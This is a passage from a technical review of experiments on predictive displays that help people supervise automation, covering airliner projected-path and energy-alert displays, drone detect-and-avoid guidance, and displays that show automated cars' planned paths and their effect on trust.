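Without the green line, every crew extended the speed brakes. The line showed that crews could leave the brakes retracted, which saved 500 pounds of fuel over the 8,000 feet of descent.

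The study wasn't designed to measure fuel, and the saving comes from comparing one short stretch of one arrival. The saving also looks high. A twin-engine airliner of about this size burns roughly 700 pounds in five minutes of cruise, and this descent would take only about five minutes, with the engines at idle for much of it. Etherington and colleagues suggest checking the saving by simulating a few days of real arrivals with the clearances that controllers gave. The simulation would show how much fuel the better descent saves, but not how often pilots would choose it.

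It is harder to predict how often pilots would choose the green line, because many of these pilots forgot it when they got busy. Etherington and colleagues expect training and daily use to fix this, and they may be right, since the pilots had years of practice with speed brakes and only a few hours with the green line. But these pilots forgot it soon after the training video, so they could also forget it on a busy night several months after a training course. If pilots used the display only when they had time to think about it, it would still save fuel but would do less for safety.

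This problem barely showed in the pilots' ratings. First officers rated the effect of the vertical display's projected path on their awareness of the aircraft's energy at 6.8 on average, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant a large increase. Captains and first officers found the path neither cluttered nor distracting. Average workload was 38 out of 100 in one role and 44 in the other, with no sign of an increase over standard displays. Acceptability averaged 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7 in the two roles.

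The study also had no failures designed to test the predictor. Some flights included system faults, but controllers made only ordinary changes to the path's speed and altitude. The study therefore can't show whether crews would catch an unwanted mode change sooner, as Vakil's pilots did, or whether they would notice if the green line was wrong. Etherington worked for Collins Aerospace, which makes cockpit electronics, while the other authors worked for NASA. That doesn't discredit the findings, and the paper openly reports that pilots forgot the display. But its recommendation to put the predictor into airliners rests mainly on pilots' comments and ratings, which a presenter's enthusiasm for a new system can easily influence.

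### Alerts for trouble ahead

A pilot who forgets to look at a projected path might still respond to an alert based on it. In the 2015–16 Langley study, the energy alerts put a pale blue circle labeled "ENERGY" on the green line where the problem would begin. A message elsewhere named the problem, such as being too high and fast on approach. A small triangle marked the message as a prediction rather than a warning about something that had already happened.

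This version worked badly, as the C grades suggest. Pilots complained of false or failed indications, symbols too small to notice, and an unclear label. Several wanted a sound as well. On all six parts of the questionnaire, the pilot flying rated workload higher with the alerts than with any other new display. Evans and colleagues attribute this to an immature design and the lack of crew procedures for using it. Faults in the predictions also explain much of the wide variation in how acceptable pilots found the alerts.

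Langley tried the alerts again in a later experiment, with display changes based on what the pilot intended to do. *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (Etherington, Uijt de Haag and colleagues, 2020) describes how late changes of clearance tested pilots' understanding of the criteria for a stable approach. It concludes that predictions can add to pilots' confusion because their inputs are uncertain and because of how far ahead they reach. For example, an alert might assume that the crew will leave the flaps where they are, when the crew plan to extend them in 20 seconds. The alert would be correct under its assumption but useless to the crew, who may stop paying attention after a few like it.

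Warnings about the present are easier to get right. *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks* (Evans, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) reports on two rounds of tests at Langley, the first in mid-2018 and the second from late 2018 to early 2019. The ten crews who tried the projected path on the New York arrival took part in the second round. In some flights, the automatic throttle failed without an alert, and the aircraft slowly lost speed. The researchers measured how much speed it had lost by the time the crew noticed.

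The median airspeed loss while cruising or entering a holding pattern was 25 knots with a standard display. It was 16 knots when white X marks on the airspeed scale showed that nothing was controlling the speed, and 13 knots with symbols for the direction of flight, speed error and acceleration in the middle of the main display. Adding a voice that called out "airspeed" after a loss of 10 knots left the median at 13, but the results varied less from crew to crew.

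The X marks appeared before the aircraft began to slow, so a crew that saw them could fix the problem at once, and some did. In two cases, nobody noticed until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls, warned of an approaching stall. Yet both the pilots flying and the pilots monitoring gave the X marks a usability grade of A+, so a pilot can find a symbol perfectly clear once aware of it and still miss it when it matters.

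Awareness ratings were very low with the voice alert in two of the three situations, but the flights in those two differed from the standard-display flights. One added a second failure unrelated to the throttle, and the other used a different fault. In cruise, where both rounds used the same flight, awareness averaged 111 with the voice alert and 74 with the standard display. Evans and colleagues suggest that the low ratings arose because pilots corrected the speed before they had worked out why it was falling. The voice alert may well leave pilots understanding less when they react, but these ratings are poor evidence of it.

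### Vertical limits at Delft

Engineers at Delft University of Technology designed a display that shows what the aircraft could do next instead of what it will do. It is a side view with a curved outline around the speeds and rates of climb or descent that the aircraft can sustain. An arrow shows the aircraft's present motion, and the pilot keeps the tip of the arrow inside the outline. The outline changes shape when the flaps or landing gear move, and dashed lines show how the next change would alter it.

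*Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes* (van Geel, Borst and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the outline with sixteen pilots, who steered a simulated Cessna Citation jet by hand throughout. Eight held private licenses, six held commercial licenses and two were military pilots. Each pilot flew five approaches with the outline and five without it, all in mild turbulence, and every approach ended in a go-around.

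With the outline, pilots kept a higher minimum speed and spent less time below the recommended final approach speed. Eleven of the sixteen never went below it on a normal run. Pilots also followed the target speeds less accurately with the outline. Both differences were statistically significant, and they largely reflect the same behavior. At the start of the go-around, the target speed was exactly the recommended minimum, which the display marked with an orange area below it. Pilots treated the minimum as a boundary and stayed a little above it. Van Geel and colleagues decline to call either way of flying safer, which seems right because too much speed on an approach can also cause trouble.

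The runs with equipment failures are the most relevant to supervisors. On one run with each display, either the landing gear stayed down or the flaps stuck at 15 degrees during the go-around. The outline's shape followed sensors on the flaps and gear rather than the pilot's levers, so it did not change when the pilot expected it to. Pilots diagnosed 12 of 16 failures with the outline and 8 of 16 without it, and they were generally quicker with it.

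Five pilots found the failure only with the outline and one found it only without, which is encouraging, but a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five if the display made no difference. Three pilots who had recently spent a lot of time in training simulators found every failure within ten seconds, whichever display they had, so practice may help more than the outline does. The simulator did not reproduce the noise and vibration of an extended landing gear, which would make that failure easier to notice in a real aircraft.

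Here too, the pilots' opinions were more favorable than the measurements supported. They said afterwards that the outline had reduced their workload, but neither their ratings after each run nor their control movements showed a difference. Even pilots who had missed both failures thought the outline must make failures easier to detect. One said that it took more attention but gave "peace of mind". That may be a fair exchange for someone steering, but peace of mind can lead a supervisor to look less often.

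Van Geel and colleagues recommend testing the display with the autopilot engaged. A pilot supervising the autopilot no longer feels through the controls that a stuck flap has changed how the aircraft flies, so seeing that the outline has the wrong shape might be more valuable. But the supervising pilot may not be looking at the display when the outline fails to move, whereas a pilot who is steering looks at it constantly.

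### One operator and an automated pilot

As aircraft become more autonomous, the supervisor may not be a pilot. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues paired each of 28 non-pilots with an automated pilot on a simulated coastal patrol. The person identified ships on a map while the automated pilot flew a search pattern. Armed ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range. In one version, the person had to steer the aircraft around them by choosing new waypoints, while in the other, the automated pilot was meant to avoid them by itself.

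The experiment compared two kinds of automation with the same sort of display, so it offers no direct evidence about projected paths, but it does show the situations such a display would have to handle. Automatic avoidance greatly reduced damage when there were many fast-moving ships, and made results more consistent, although missions took longer. Sometimes the avoidance software couldn't find a safe route. The aircraft then continued toward a ship without any warning, and was damaged if the person supervising it didn't step in.

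A projected path entering a ship's range would have made that danger visible if it showed what the software was about to do. Showing the route the software was supposed to find would have made matters worse. People would still have had to look at the projection while they were busy identifying ships.

The busiest missions gave weak evidence that the more capable automation reduced situation awareness. About 70% of people answered a factual question correctly when they were responsible for avoiding ships, compared with 44% when the automated pilot was. But the two conditions used different questions, and those in the second may have been harder. One example from the first condition asked how many red targets had appeared and accepted an answer that was off by one, while an example from the second asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that people looked at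 the control station just as much with either kind of automation.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | People | Who or what flew | What was new | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1996 | 8 pilots | Autopilot, set by a researcher | Vertical display with projected path and mode labels | When pilots reported a problem |
| Ames | 10 crews | Autopilot or pilot, as the crew chose | Three additions together | Margins from a stall or loss of control |
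| Langley, 2015–16 | 11 crews | Crew, using the automation | Each addition separately | Questionnaires |
| Langley, 2018–19 | 10 crews | Crew, using the automation | Projected path | Questionnaires, fuel on one descent |
| Delft | 16 pilots | Pilot, by hand | Outline of vertical limits | Speed and altitude errors, failures diagnosed |
| Coastal patrol | 28 non-pilots | Automated pilot | Automatic avoidance, no new display | Damage, time, factual questions |

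The MIT experiment measured how soon pilots noticed a problem, which is what matters most to a supervisor. But it compared a complete vertical display with an empty space, so the gains could have come from the side view, the projected path, the mode labels or all of them together. In the first Langley study, crews already had a side view, so adding the green line tested the projected path itself, but Evans and colleagues' results from it are ratings, not detection times. The missing experiment would combine the two designs by giving pilots the same side view, with and without the projected path, and measuring how long they take to notice when the autopilot does something unwanted.

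Such an experiment would need more people than any of these had. The two pilots in a crew talk to each other, so ten crews provide only ten independent results. Suppose a display reduced the share of pilots who miss a failure from a half to a quarter, which is about the difference at Delft. If each pilot faced only one real surprise, researchers would need nearly 60 pilots with the display and nearly 60 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few laboratories can recruit 120 airline pilots, which helps to explain why questionnaires are so common in this research.

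Some of the flights should also show a wrong projected path. These studies gathered evidence about mistaken automation largely by accident, from Langley's faulty energy alerts and from avoidance software that sometimes found no route. A researcher could instead deliberately draw the green line leveling off at 11,000 feet while the autopilot is set to continue through that altitude. If pilots with the line took longer than pilots without it to notice that the aircraft would not level off, researchers would have to weigh that delay against the minute pilots gained at MIT.

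## Experiments on avoiding traffic and obstacles

An aircraft's computer can look up what its own autopilot will do next, but it usually can't do this for another aircraft. To forecast how close the two will come, it has to project both paths, so an error in either projection affects the forecast.

Suppose neither aircraft changes speed or direction. If **r** is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and **w** is its relative velocity, they come closest after a time

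t = −(**r** · **w**) / (**w** · **w**)

and the distance between them is then the length of **r** + **w**t. The dot means multiplying the eastward parts together, multiplying the northward parts together, and adding the two results.

In an invented example, one aircraft flies north at 300 knots, or five nautical miles per minute. Another at the same altitude starts 12 miles east and 10 miles north of it and flies west at the same speed. The formula gives a closest approach of 1.4 miles after 2.2 minutes. The first aircraft reaches the point where their paths cross after 2 minutes and the second after 2.4, but the crossing lines on a map look like a collision. A pilot therefore has to compare times as well as lines. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the second aircraft turns right by five degrees at the start, the closest approach falls to 0.7 miles.

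### Adding the other aircraft's path

In the mid-1990s, US aviation authorities were considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and take over much of the responsibility for avoiding other aircraft. Wickens and Morphew tested how much prediction these pilots would need. Fifteen flight instructors took part, according to the report's method section and statistics, although its abstract gives eighteen.

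Each pilot flew 60 short scenarios on a desktop simulator, each with one other aircraft nearby. In nine out of ten scenarios, the other aircraft would come within three miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically unless the pilot maneuvered. To simulate looking out of the window, pilots also had to watch a strip at the top of the screen for faint ellipses.

All three displays showed the pilot's own path projected 45 seconds ahead, and the second added a similar line for the other aircraft. The third had both lines and a "threat vector", a short line attached to the pilot's projected path at the point of closest approach. It pointed toward the other aircraft's predicted position at that moment, and its length equaled the required horizontal separation. If it touched the other aircraft's line, the two aircraft would come too close, and both aircraft symbols lit up. Pilots therefore did not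 have to work out the timing themselves, as they do when a display shows only crossing lines.

Wickens and Morphew found that predicted conflicts, in which the aircraft were on course to come too close, became significantly less frequent with each addition. Actual conflicts also became less frequent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The result for predicted conflicts is less impressive than it sounds, because the threat vector showed pilots directly when they were in one. Pilots had instructions to keep the vector's tip away from the other aircraft's line, so a low count partly shows that they could follow the symbol.

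Pilots rated the task as less mentally demanding with each addition. However, the threat vector led them to turn more and fly further, which may have offset some of the reduction in effort. With every display, they took about four seconds to notice an ellipse and missed about 30% of them, so the predictions did not give them measurably more time to look elsewhere.

The other aircraft never changed its heading, speed or programmed climb or descent in response to events, and pilots learned this from the instructions. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of a prediction that pilots had good reason to trust. Real traffic turns and levels off, and a display without information about these changes can show a wrong prediction when the pilot most needs an accurate one.

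### Showing what the other pilot intends

One remedy is for aircraft to send each other their autopilot settings or planned routes. Barhydt and Hansman (1997), in *Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays*, tested this at MIT with eight airline pilots and four displays, each with more information about the other aircraft's intentions:

- **Basic:** its position, its relative altitude and an arrow if it was climbing or descending, as on existing collision-avoidance displays
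- **Rate:** its current heading as well
- **Commanded state:** the heading and altitude that its autopilot was turning, climbing or descending to
- **Planned path:** its programmed route, with the altitude at each waypoint

The last three displays also had a side view based on Vakil's vertical display, and colored the part of the pilot's own path where there would be a violation, meaning that the aircraft would come within two miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically of each other.

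Pilots maneuvered earlier with the rate and commanded-state displays than with the basic one, and earliest with the planned-path display. Violations seemed to become rarer as the displays showed more information, but with 48 conflicts per display, the differences were not statistically significant.

The timing of the colored warning seems to have mattered more than drawing the other aircraft's planned path. In one scenario, two aircraft were going to climb and descend through the pilot's path. The planned-path display could warn 160 seconds ahead because it had data on the coming changes, while the rate and commanded-state displays warned only 56 seconds ahead. Pilots maneuvered 78 seconds earlier with the planned path and had significantly fewer violations. In another scenario, where an aircraft overtook from behind while descending, all three displays warned at the same time, and the planned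 path gave no clear advantage.

When pilots waited until the last 20 seconds to maneuver, they failed to keep the aircraft apart more than 80% of the time. They had no separation violations when they maneuvered at least two minutes ahead. However, even longer warnings might lead pilots to turn unnecessarily, since more of the predicted conflicts would resolve themselves.

In one scenario in the experiment, an aircraft descended toward the pilot's altitude but was set to level off safely, 1,000 feet above. The commanded-state and planned-path displays both showed that it would level off, yet pilots maneuvered in five of six cases with the commanded-state display and in all four with the planned-path display. Barhydt and Hansman had kept the colored warning on until the aircraft began to level off, because the other pilot might change the setting or fail to follow it. Pilots therefore saw the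 planned level-off and a warning at the same time, and they nearly always acted on the warning. They may have missed the intended altitude or been unwilling to rely on it. With so few cases it is hard to tell, but either explanation is a problem for designers who hope that showing intentions will prevent unnecessary maneuvers.

A second experiment, with eight different pilots, separated the effect of showing intentions from the effect of giving warnings. Pilots used either the basic or the commanded-state display, with no warning, a warning up to two minutes ahead, or a warning at any range. Each addition to the basic display reduced violations in direct comparisons. However, the overall analysis found no significant effect of either the intentions or the warnings on violations, which makes the reductions less certain.

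The evidence is clearer that the two kinds of information worked together. With the two-minute warning, pilots took 42 seconds to maneuver on the basic display but only 14 seconds when they could see the other aircraft's commanded heading and altitude. Apparently, they found it easier to act on a warning when they could see the reason for it. When the warning came much earlier, they waited more than a minute before maneuvering and did no better at staying apart.

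The second experiment left out the side view. Its pilots still did about as well in the overtaking scenario, which was purely vertical, as the first group had done with the side view. The comparison covers only eight conflicts per display and involves different groups of pilots, but it suggests that a side view matters less for avoiding traffic when the map already shows relative altitude and the altitude at which the other aircraft will level off.

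Pilots in the first experiment preferred the commanded-state display, and more than half found the planned path too cluttered. The planned-path display also depended on the most optimistic technical assumptions. The experiment assumed that every aircraft was following a programmed route and could transmit it, but an aircraft whose pilot is steering by hand has no planned path to send. The simulated aircraft also climbed and descended at constant rates between waypoints.

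### Keeping drones well clear

Researchers have tested detect-and-avoid displays more thoroughly than most, usually by counting losses of well clear. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, give the definition that a US standards committee adopted. The aircraft must be within 450 feet vertically and on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and a measure of the time remaining must be below 35 seconds. If r is the distance between them, c is the speed at which it is shrinking and D is 4,000 feet, the time is

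(r² − D²) / (r × c)

When two aircraft are approaching head-on at a combined 300 knots, this falls to 35 seconds at a distance of about three nautical miles.

*An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2017) describes a 2016 FAA test of four displays, in which 32 pilots flew 1,008 encounters. Half were drone pilots and half were pilots of conventional aircraft. The basic display showed projected positions and alerts. The other three added the point of closest approach, shaded map areas to avoid, or colored bands marking headings and altitudes to avoid. Each pilot flew about eight encounters with each display and afterwards estimated how many losses of separation had occurred.

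| Display | Average losses in eight encounters | Pilots' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.59 | 1.34 |
| Closest approach | 2.39 | 1.73 |
| Shaded areas | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Colored bands | 1.97 | 1.25 |

The shaded areas reduced losses by 39% and the bands by 24%. The evidence is strong for the shaded areas but weaker for the bands. Williams and colleagues give a p-value of 0.04 for the bands, which fits a test that looks only for an improvement. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.08. The shaded areas did not do significantly better than the bands, and marking the closest approach had no clear effect.

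Pilots were too optimistic with every display, and most of all with the basic one, where they noticed only about half of their losses. This is understandable, because the basic display didn't mark when a loss had occurred. Their rankings of the displays still matched the number of losses, so opinions are sometimes a useful guide to which design is better, even when they overstate how well it works.

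Williams and colleagues suggest that the shaded areas may have helped by showing urgency. An area close to the aircraft needs action sooner than one far ahead, whereas a band at the edge of the map shows only that a heading is unsafe. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

The band display gave vertical guidance by coloring the altitude scale. The shaded areas gave none, but pilots did at least as well with the shaded areas. When pilots changed altitude, they mostly just climbed or descended 1,000 feet. Williams and colleagues conclude that vertical bands may be less useful than horizontal ones. That is plausible for these encounters, but the experiment didn't test the bands without the colored altitude scale, so it couldn't measure what the scale contributed.

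Pilots again did much better when warned earlier. They failed to stay well clear of other aircraft in 91% of encounters when the first alert came no more than 40 seconds before the closest approach, but in 11% when it came more than 85 seconds before. Four of the 1,008 encounters were near mid-air collisions.

### NASA's comparison of bands and planning tools

Bands had a larger benefit in NASA's experiment with sixteen military drone pilots, which compared four displays. One display gave information and alerts without suggesting where to go. Another added a planning tool that let the pilot point an arrow at a heading, and the arrow's color showed whether turning there would cause an alert. The other two showed colored bands all the time. One had yellow bands with green ones for recovering separation, and the other distinguished three levels of alert.

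Mueller and colleagues counted only the losses of well clear for which they held the pilot responsible. With information alone, pilots lost well clear in just under 20% of encounters, compared with about 10% with the planning tool and 6% and 4% with the two kinds of bands. Both kinds of bands were significantly better than information alone. The planning tool contained much the same information as the bands, but pilots had to search for it one heading at a time while the other aircraft came closer.

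The bands also helped pilots judge when an encounter was over. Some pilots avoided the other aircraft but then turned back toward their route too soon, causing the loss they had just prevented. This happened only twice with the yellow bands and never with the three-level bands. A projected path for the drone alone wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the pilot needs to know what would happen on a path the drone isn't yet following.

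The FAA's figures include losses that began with a very late warning, while NASA's exclude many of those, so the rates aren't comparable. Pilots in the FAA experiment also saw no other traffic until the first alert, whereas NASA's pilots could sometimes watch a band growing toward their heading and get ready to turn. This may explain part of the larger benefit in NASA's experiment.

NASA also gave half of the pilots imperfect positions for the other aircraft, and found no effect on the number of losses. This is only limited evidence that unreliable predictions are harmless, because the errors were small and so were the groups. The displayed altitude jumped by an average of 18 feet from one measurement to the next, half as much as in the flight tests that NASA used for comparison. With eight pilots in each group, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

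A missing warning can mislead a supervisor just as a wrong projected path can. Because of a software fault, the program treated the danger as over once two aircraft had begun to move apart, even if they were still too close, and gave no alert. All of the losses that NASA attributed to pilots using the three-level bands happened this way, although other parts of the display showed that the aircraft would be very close.

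NASA's figures also depend on how it counts such cases. Shively and Fern (2016), in *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations*, give lower rates for what appears to be the same experiment: 9% with information alone, 4% with the planning tool, 3% with the yellow bands and none with the three-level bands. Leaving out the losses between diverging aircraft would explain the zero. The bands have lower rates than the other displays in both sets of figures, so either set supports choosing them, but any estimate of how safe the drones would be depends on which set is right.

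### One suggested maneuver or a range of choices

Bands leave the pilot to choose among the maneuvers that they don't rule out, whereas other displays recommend a single one.

In an earlier NASA experiment, nine drone pilots flew with information alone, with the planning tool, with a recommended maneuver, and with both the tool and a recommendation. *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* (Rorie and Fern, 2015) found that recommendations significantly shortened the time pilots took to enter a first maneuver once they had started. Pilots didn't start any sooner with recommendations, and total response time did not differ significantly between displays.

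Part of the saving came from the controls. The software entered its recommendation into the autopilot settings, so a pilot who agreed had nothing to type. Pilots followed 70% of the recommendations. Rejecting the other 30% could be a healthy sign that they were checking the advice, or they could have rejected good advice and lost time. Response times don't show which. Rorie and Fern report that losses were fewest when pilots had both tools, but Shively and Fern report that the differences were not significant.

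This experiment didn't include bands. An Air Force study, which Shively and Fern summarize briefly, did compare bands with a recommended maneuver. Pilots responded faster with bands than with either information or recommendations, and they had the fewest losses with bands and with an advanced information display. None of these differences was statistically significant. The standards committee made bands part of the minimum requirement. The experiments give much stronger support for choosing bands over plain information than for choosing them over a good recommendation.

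In a newer study, Stroeve and colleagues showed nine remote pilots videos of two drones on crossing paths. In one set of videos, yellow bands marked the headings to avoid. In the other, the display drew a complete recommended route around the other drone and back toward the destination. It also showed the other drone's route and how far apart the two drones would pass. Eight pilots preferred the recommended route and one had no preference. The pilots also rated the recommended route as more competent and trustworthy, and agreed more with the turns it led to.

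The videos made the bands look worse than they might be in practice. A simulated pilot always turned to the nearest edge of a band and turned back as soon as the band receded. This made its drone zigzag, and in one encounter the drone ended up flying alongside the other one without getting any closer to its destination. Several participants said they would have turned the other way at first and passed behind. A person who knows where both drones are going can avoid the zigzag, even though the bands don't use that information.

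The two displays that Stroeve and colleagues compared also differed in several ways. The route display used both drones' plans and gave its first guidance 160 to 169 seconds before they would have collided, while the bands appeared about 100 seconds before. In earlier computer simulations, the route system prevented every loss of well clear, while the band system had losses in 25% of runs. Those simulations included sensor errors and delays but used software pilots. This work has not yet shown that people flying with the suggested route keep further from other aircraft.

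In a helicopter experiment at Delft, eight pilots made poorer decisions when the display suggested a single trajectory than when it showed the range of possible ones. A pilot who sees only one route may judge whether it is acceptable without looking for a better one. By contrast, a study of obstacle avoidance with twelve pilots found that the display had no significant effect on objective performance.

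The results may differ because one task involved more decision-making than the other. Choosing a trajectory requires comparing alternatives, so a display that hides most of them can lead to worse choices. Pilots facing an obstacle may be able to see for themselves that several ways around it will work, so they do about equally well whatever the display shows. The obstacle experiment also had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Neither result settles whether advice is better than limits when a drone pilot has 30 seconds to avoid an aircraft that nobody can see.

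Asking a pilot to compare alternatives mainly adds delay when time is short and the software has all the relevant data. If the data omit something the pilot knows about, such as a storm on the suggested route, seeing the range of possible trajectories makes it easier to find another way. A useful experiment would include some recommendations that avoid the nearest aircraft but lead toward a hazard missing from the software's data. Researchers could then compare the time pilots save with good recommendations against the harm from bad ones.

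### Sharing the decision with a controller

If there is time, a drone pilot who sees a conflict should ask an air traffic controller before turning, because the controller may be managing other aircraft nearby or have a different plan for resolving the conflict. For the most urgent alerts, the pilot should maneuver first and tell the controller afterwards.

Shively and Fern report average response times of about 24 seconds when pilots had to ask air traffic control and 14 seconds when they didn't. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the extra ten seconds bring the aircraft 0.8 nautical miles closer. A display that helps the pilot choose faster can shorten only part of the response time, because bands don't reduce the wait for a busy radio frequency.

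Pilots weren't always sure which rule applied. After the FAA experiment, 16 of 29 said that at the middle alert level they would maneuver before calling the controller, though that level was meant to leave time to call first. They may have learned this from the experiment, in which every alert led to a loss unless they acted. In normal operations, many alerts would need no maneuver, and turning first could create a new conflict that only the controller would have foreseen.

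The experiments made the controller's job unusually easy. A researcher played the controller in the FAA study, and NASA told its controllers not to refuse any request. Controllers therefore added a realistic delay but never proposed a competing plan. A pilot whose display shows a clear heading might become less willing to accept a controller's instruction to go another way, even when the controller is right. To test this, researchers would need to give the pilot and the controller different information about the same aircraft, then measure how long they take to agree and whether they choose the safer maneuver.

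## Experiments with automated and remotely driven cars

An airliner's crew often has a minute or more to deal with a mistake by the autopilot, but the driver of an automated car may have only a few seconds and may be looking at a phone when the mistake occurs. Most drivers also have far less training than pilots, and pedestrians, unlike airliners, don't carry transponders that report their position. Projected paths in cars are correspondingly shorter. NASA's cockpit predictor projected five minutes ahead, while the software in one experiment with cars projected three seconds ahead.

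People do quite different jobs with these cars, so a display that suits one job may be little use for another. A passenger or supervisor mostly wants to know whether the car has detected a hazard and how it will respond. A driver who takes over has to choose quickly between braking and steering. A remote driver has to steer using delayed video.

### Riding in a car that shows its plan

The software in an automated car detects objects, predicts how they will move and plans the car's maneuver. A display can show the results of any of these stages. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) compared all eight combinations online, including no display. The researchers filmed a drive through busy streets in Ulm, Germany, from the passenger seat and added graphics that seemed to appear on the windshield. Colored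 overlays marked the people, vehicles and signs that the software had detected. Circles above pedestrians showed whether they were likely to cross, and arrows showed where other vehicles would go. Similar arrows in front of the car showed its planned path. Each of the 216 American participants watched one version and filled in questionnaires.

In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 238 Americans and a drive of nearly seven minutes through a calmer town. The display showed the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. This time, real planning software supplied the planned path.

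The two experiments disagree on almost everything they have in common:

| Added to the display | Rating | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own plan | Trust (1 to 5) | Fell from 3.54 to 3.11 | Rose from 3.41 to 3.71 |
| Car's own plan | Clear what the car will do next (1 to 7) | No significant effect | Rose from 4.90 to 5.10 |
| Movements of others | Mental workload (1 to 20) | Rose from 9.89 to 12.40 | No significant effect |
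| Movements of others | Quality of the steering (1 to 7) | Fell from 5.99 to 5.64 | Rose from 5.51 to 5.93 |

Both experiments tested dozens of ratings, so a few differences should appear by chance. The two differences in trust are unlikely to be among them (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so something about the drives or the graphics probably reversed the effect. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw the planned path rated their understanding higher if the display also marked detected objects, so a path that slows or bends for no visible reason may be unsettling. That can't fully explain the reversal, because the 2023 display raised trust without marking any detected objects, although a calm drive may also need less explanation.

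No display significantly changed overall situation awareness in either experiment. Participants rated their own awareness, as the pilots at Langley did, and were not asked factual questions, such as which pedestrian was about to cross. In the 2022 experiment, showing the predicted movements of other road users made the drive feel more demanding.

The steering ratings show how easily a display can change people's opinion of a car. Everyone in the 2023 experiment watched the same drive, and a researcher steered by hand, which left more of the car's computing power for recording data. People who saw the predicted paths of other vehicles still rated the "automated" steering and braking higher. The displayed path for the car itself was the one the software planned, but the car went where the researcher steered it. No participant mentioned a mismatch. The differences may have been too small to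 see, but a supervisor who is meant to catch the automation's mistakes needs to notice when the car departs from the displayed path.

### Whether trust followed reliability

A display should increase people's trust in a car only if the car drives well. To test this, researchers have to vary how well the car drives. Suppose people without a display rate their trust at 3.4 in a good car and 3.2 in one that often misjudges traffic. A display that adds 0.3 to both ratings makes people more trusting but no better at telling the cars apart. A useful display might raise the first rating to 3.7 and lower the second to 2.6.

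Neither experiment varied the car's reliability, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that testing calibration would require comparing different levels of capability. So neither the rise in trust in 2023 nor the fall in 2022 is evidence that trust became more accurate.

The 2022 paper argues that participants trusted the car too much until they saw how its software worked. Participants rated the car's recognition of pedestrians at 5.65 out of 7 without the predictions and 4.51 with them. Real software produced the pedestrian predictions, which flickered and contained visible mistakes, so a lower rating was reasonable. But the argument doesn't explain well why showing the planned path also reduced trust. The researchers had drawn that path by hand in a video editor, so it couldn't have revealed a real weakness in the planning software.

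Some studies have deliberately shown people wrong information. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Woide and others in which a bird's-eye display of nearby vehicles increased trust only if people could check it against the road, and showing vehicles that didn't exist reduced trust. This is encouraging, but a nonexistent vehicle is easier to catch than a planned path that will pass too close to a cyclist in two seconds, because the path looks normal until the car gets there.

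An explanation can also keep people's trust in a car high when it should fall. The 2023 paper cites evidence from Kraus and others that a car that explains its behavior well can keep people's trust after a malfunction. That is a good result if the malfunction was harmless and won't recur, but if it was a sign of worse problems to come, the explanation has led people to disregard a useful warning.

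To study repeated exposure, Jansen and colleagues showed fifty people videos of real drives twice a day for three days, with the car's detections and its predictions about pedestrians, including mistakes, drawn on the windshield. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days. Every video included the graphics, so the rise may have come from watching a car complete several journeys without a crash. In a five-day simulator study also described in the paper, trust stayed level. Participants in the three-day study complained about unstable detections and asked to see the car's intended path, which the display did not show.

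*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) followed 74 people over three days to study displays that designers had tuned by computer optimization. It also cites research in real vehicles, where showing detected objects and the planned path made the display more useful and improved people's experience of the ride. That research is stronger evidence than an online video study because the passengers could feel the car brake. However, usefulness and experience are much weaker evidence for a display than whether it helps people catch a mistake.

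### Explaining the reason as well as the path

A planned path shows what the car will do but not why. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared messages about what the car had noticed, what that meant and what would happen next. Trust was highest with messages about meaning, significantly higher than with forecasts. This suggests that a forecast may add little once people know the reason for a maneuver. But mental workload was higher with messages about meaning than with no explanation, especially when the message was only visual.

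The information people trust most may also differ from the information that helps them most. In an experiment by Koo and others, summarized in the 2022 paper from Ulm, drivers trusted a partly automated car most when it told them why it was acting. Messages about how it was acting could overload them, but they drove most safely when they received both kinds of message, despite the extra information. Jansen and colleagues describe a study by Omeiza and others in which explanations of causes helped people predict what the car would do without directly increasing their trust. Both studies measured performance as well as opinion, and in both, the most helpful display would not have stood out on a trust questionnaire.

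### A colored path at takeover

Some automated cars let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. Drivers then have a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and choose a maneuver. An augmented-reality display can help by making graphics appear to lie on the road. Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann studied such displays in 2014. Slides published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research program on automated driving, list three versions: no augmented reality, red and green.

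As on the displays for drone pilots, red only rules out a maneuver, while green suggests one.

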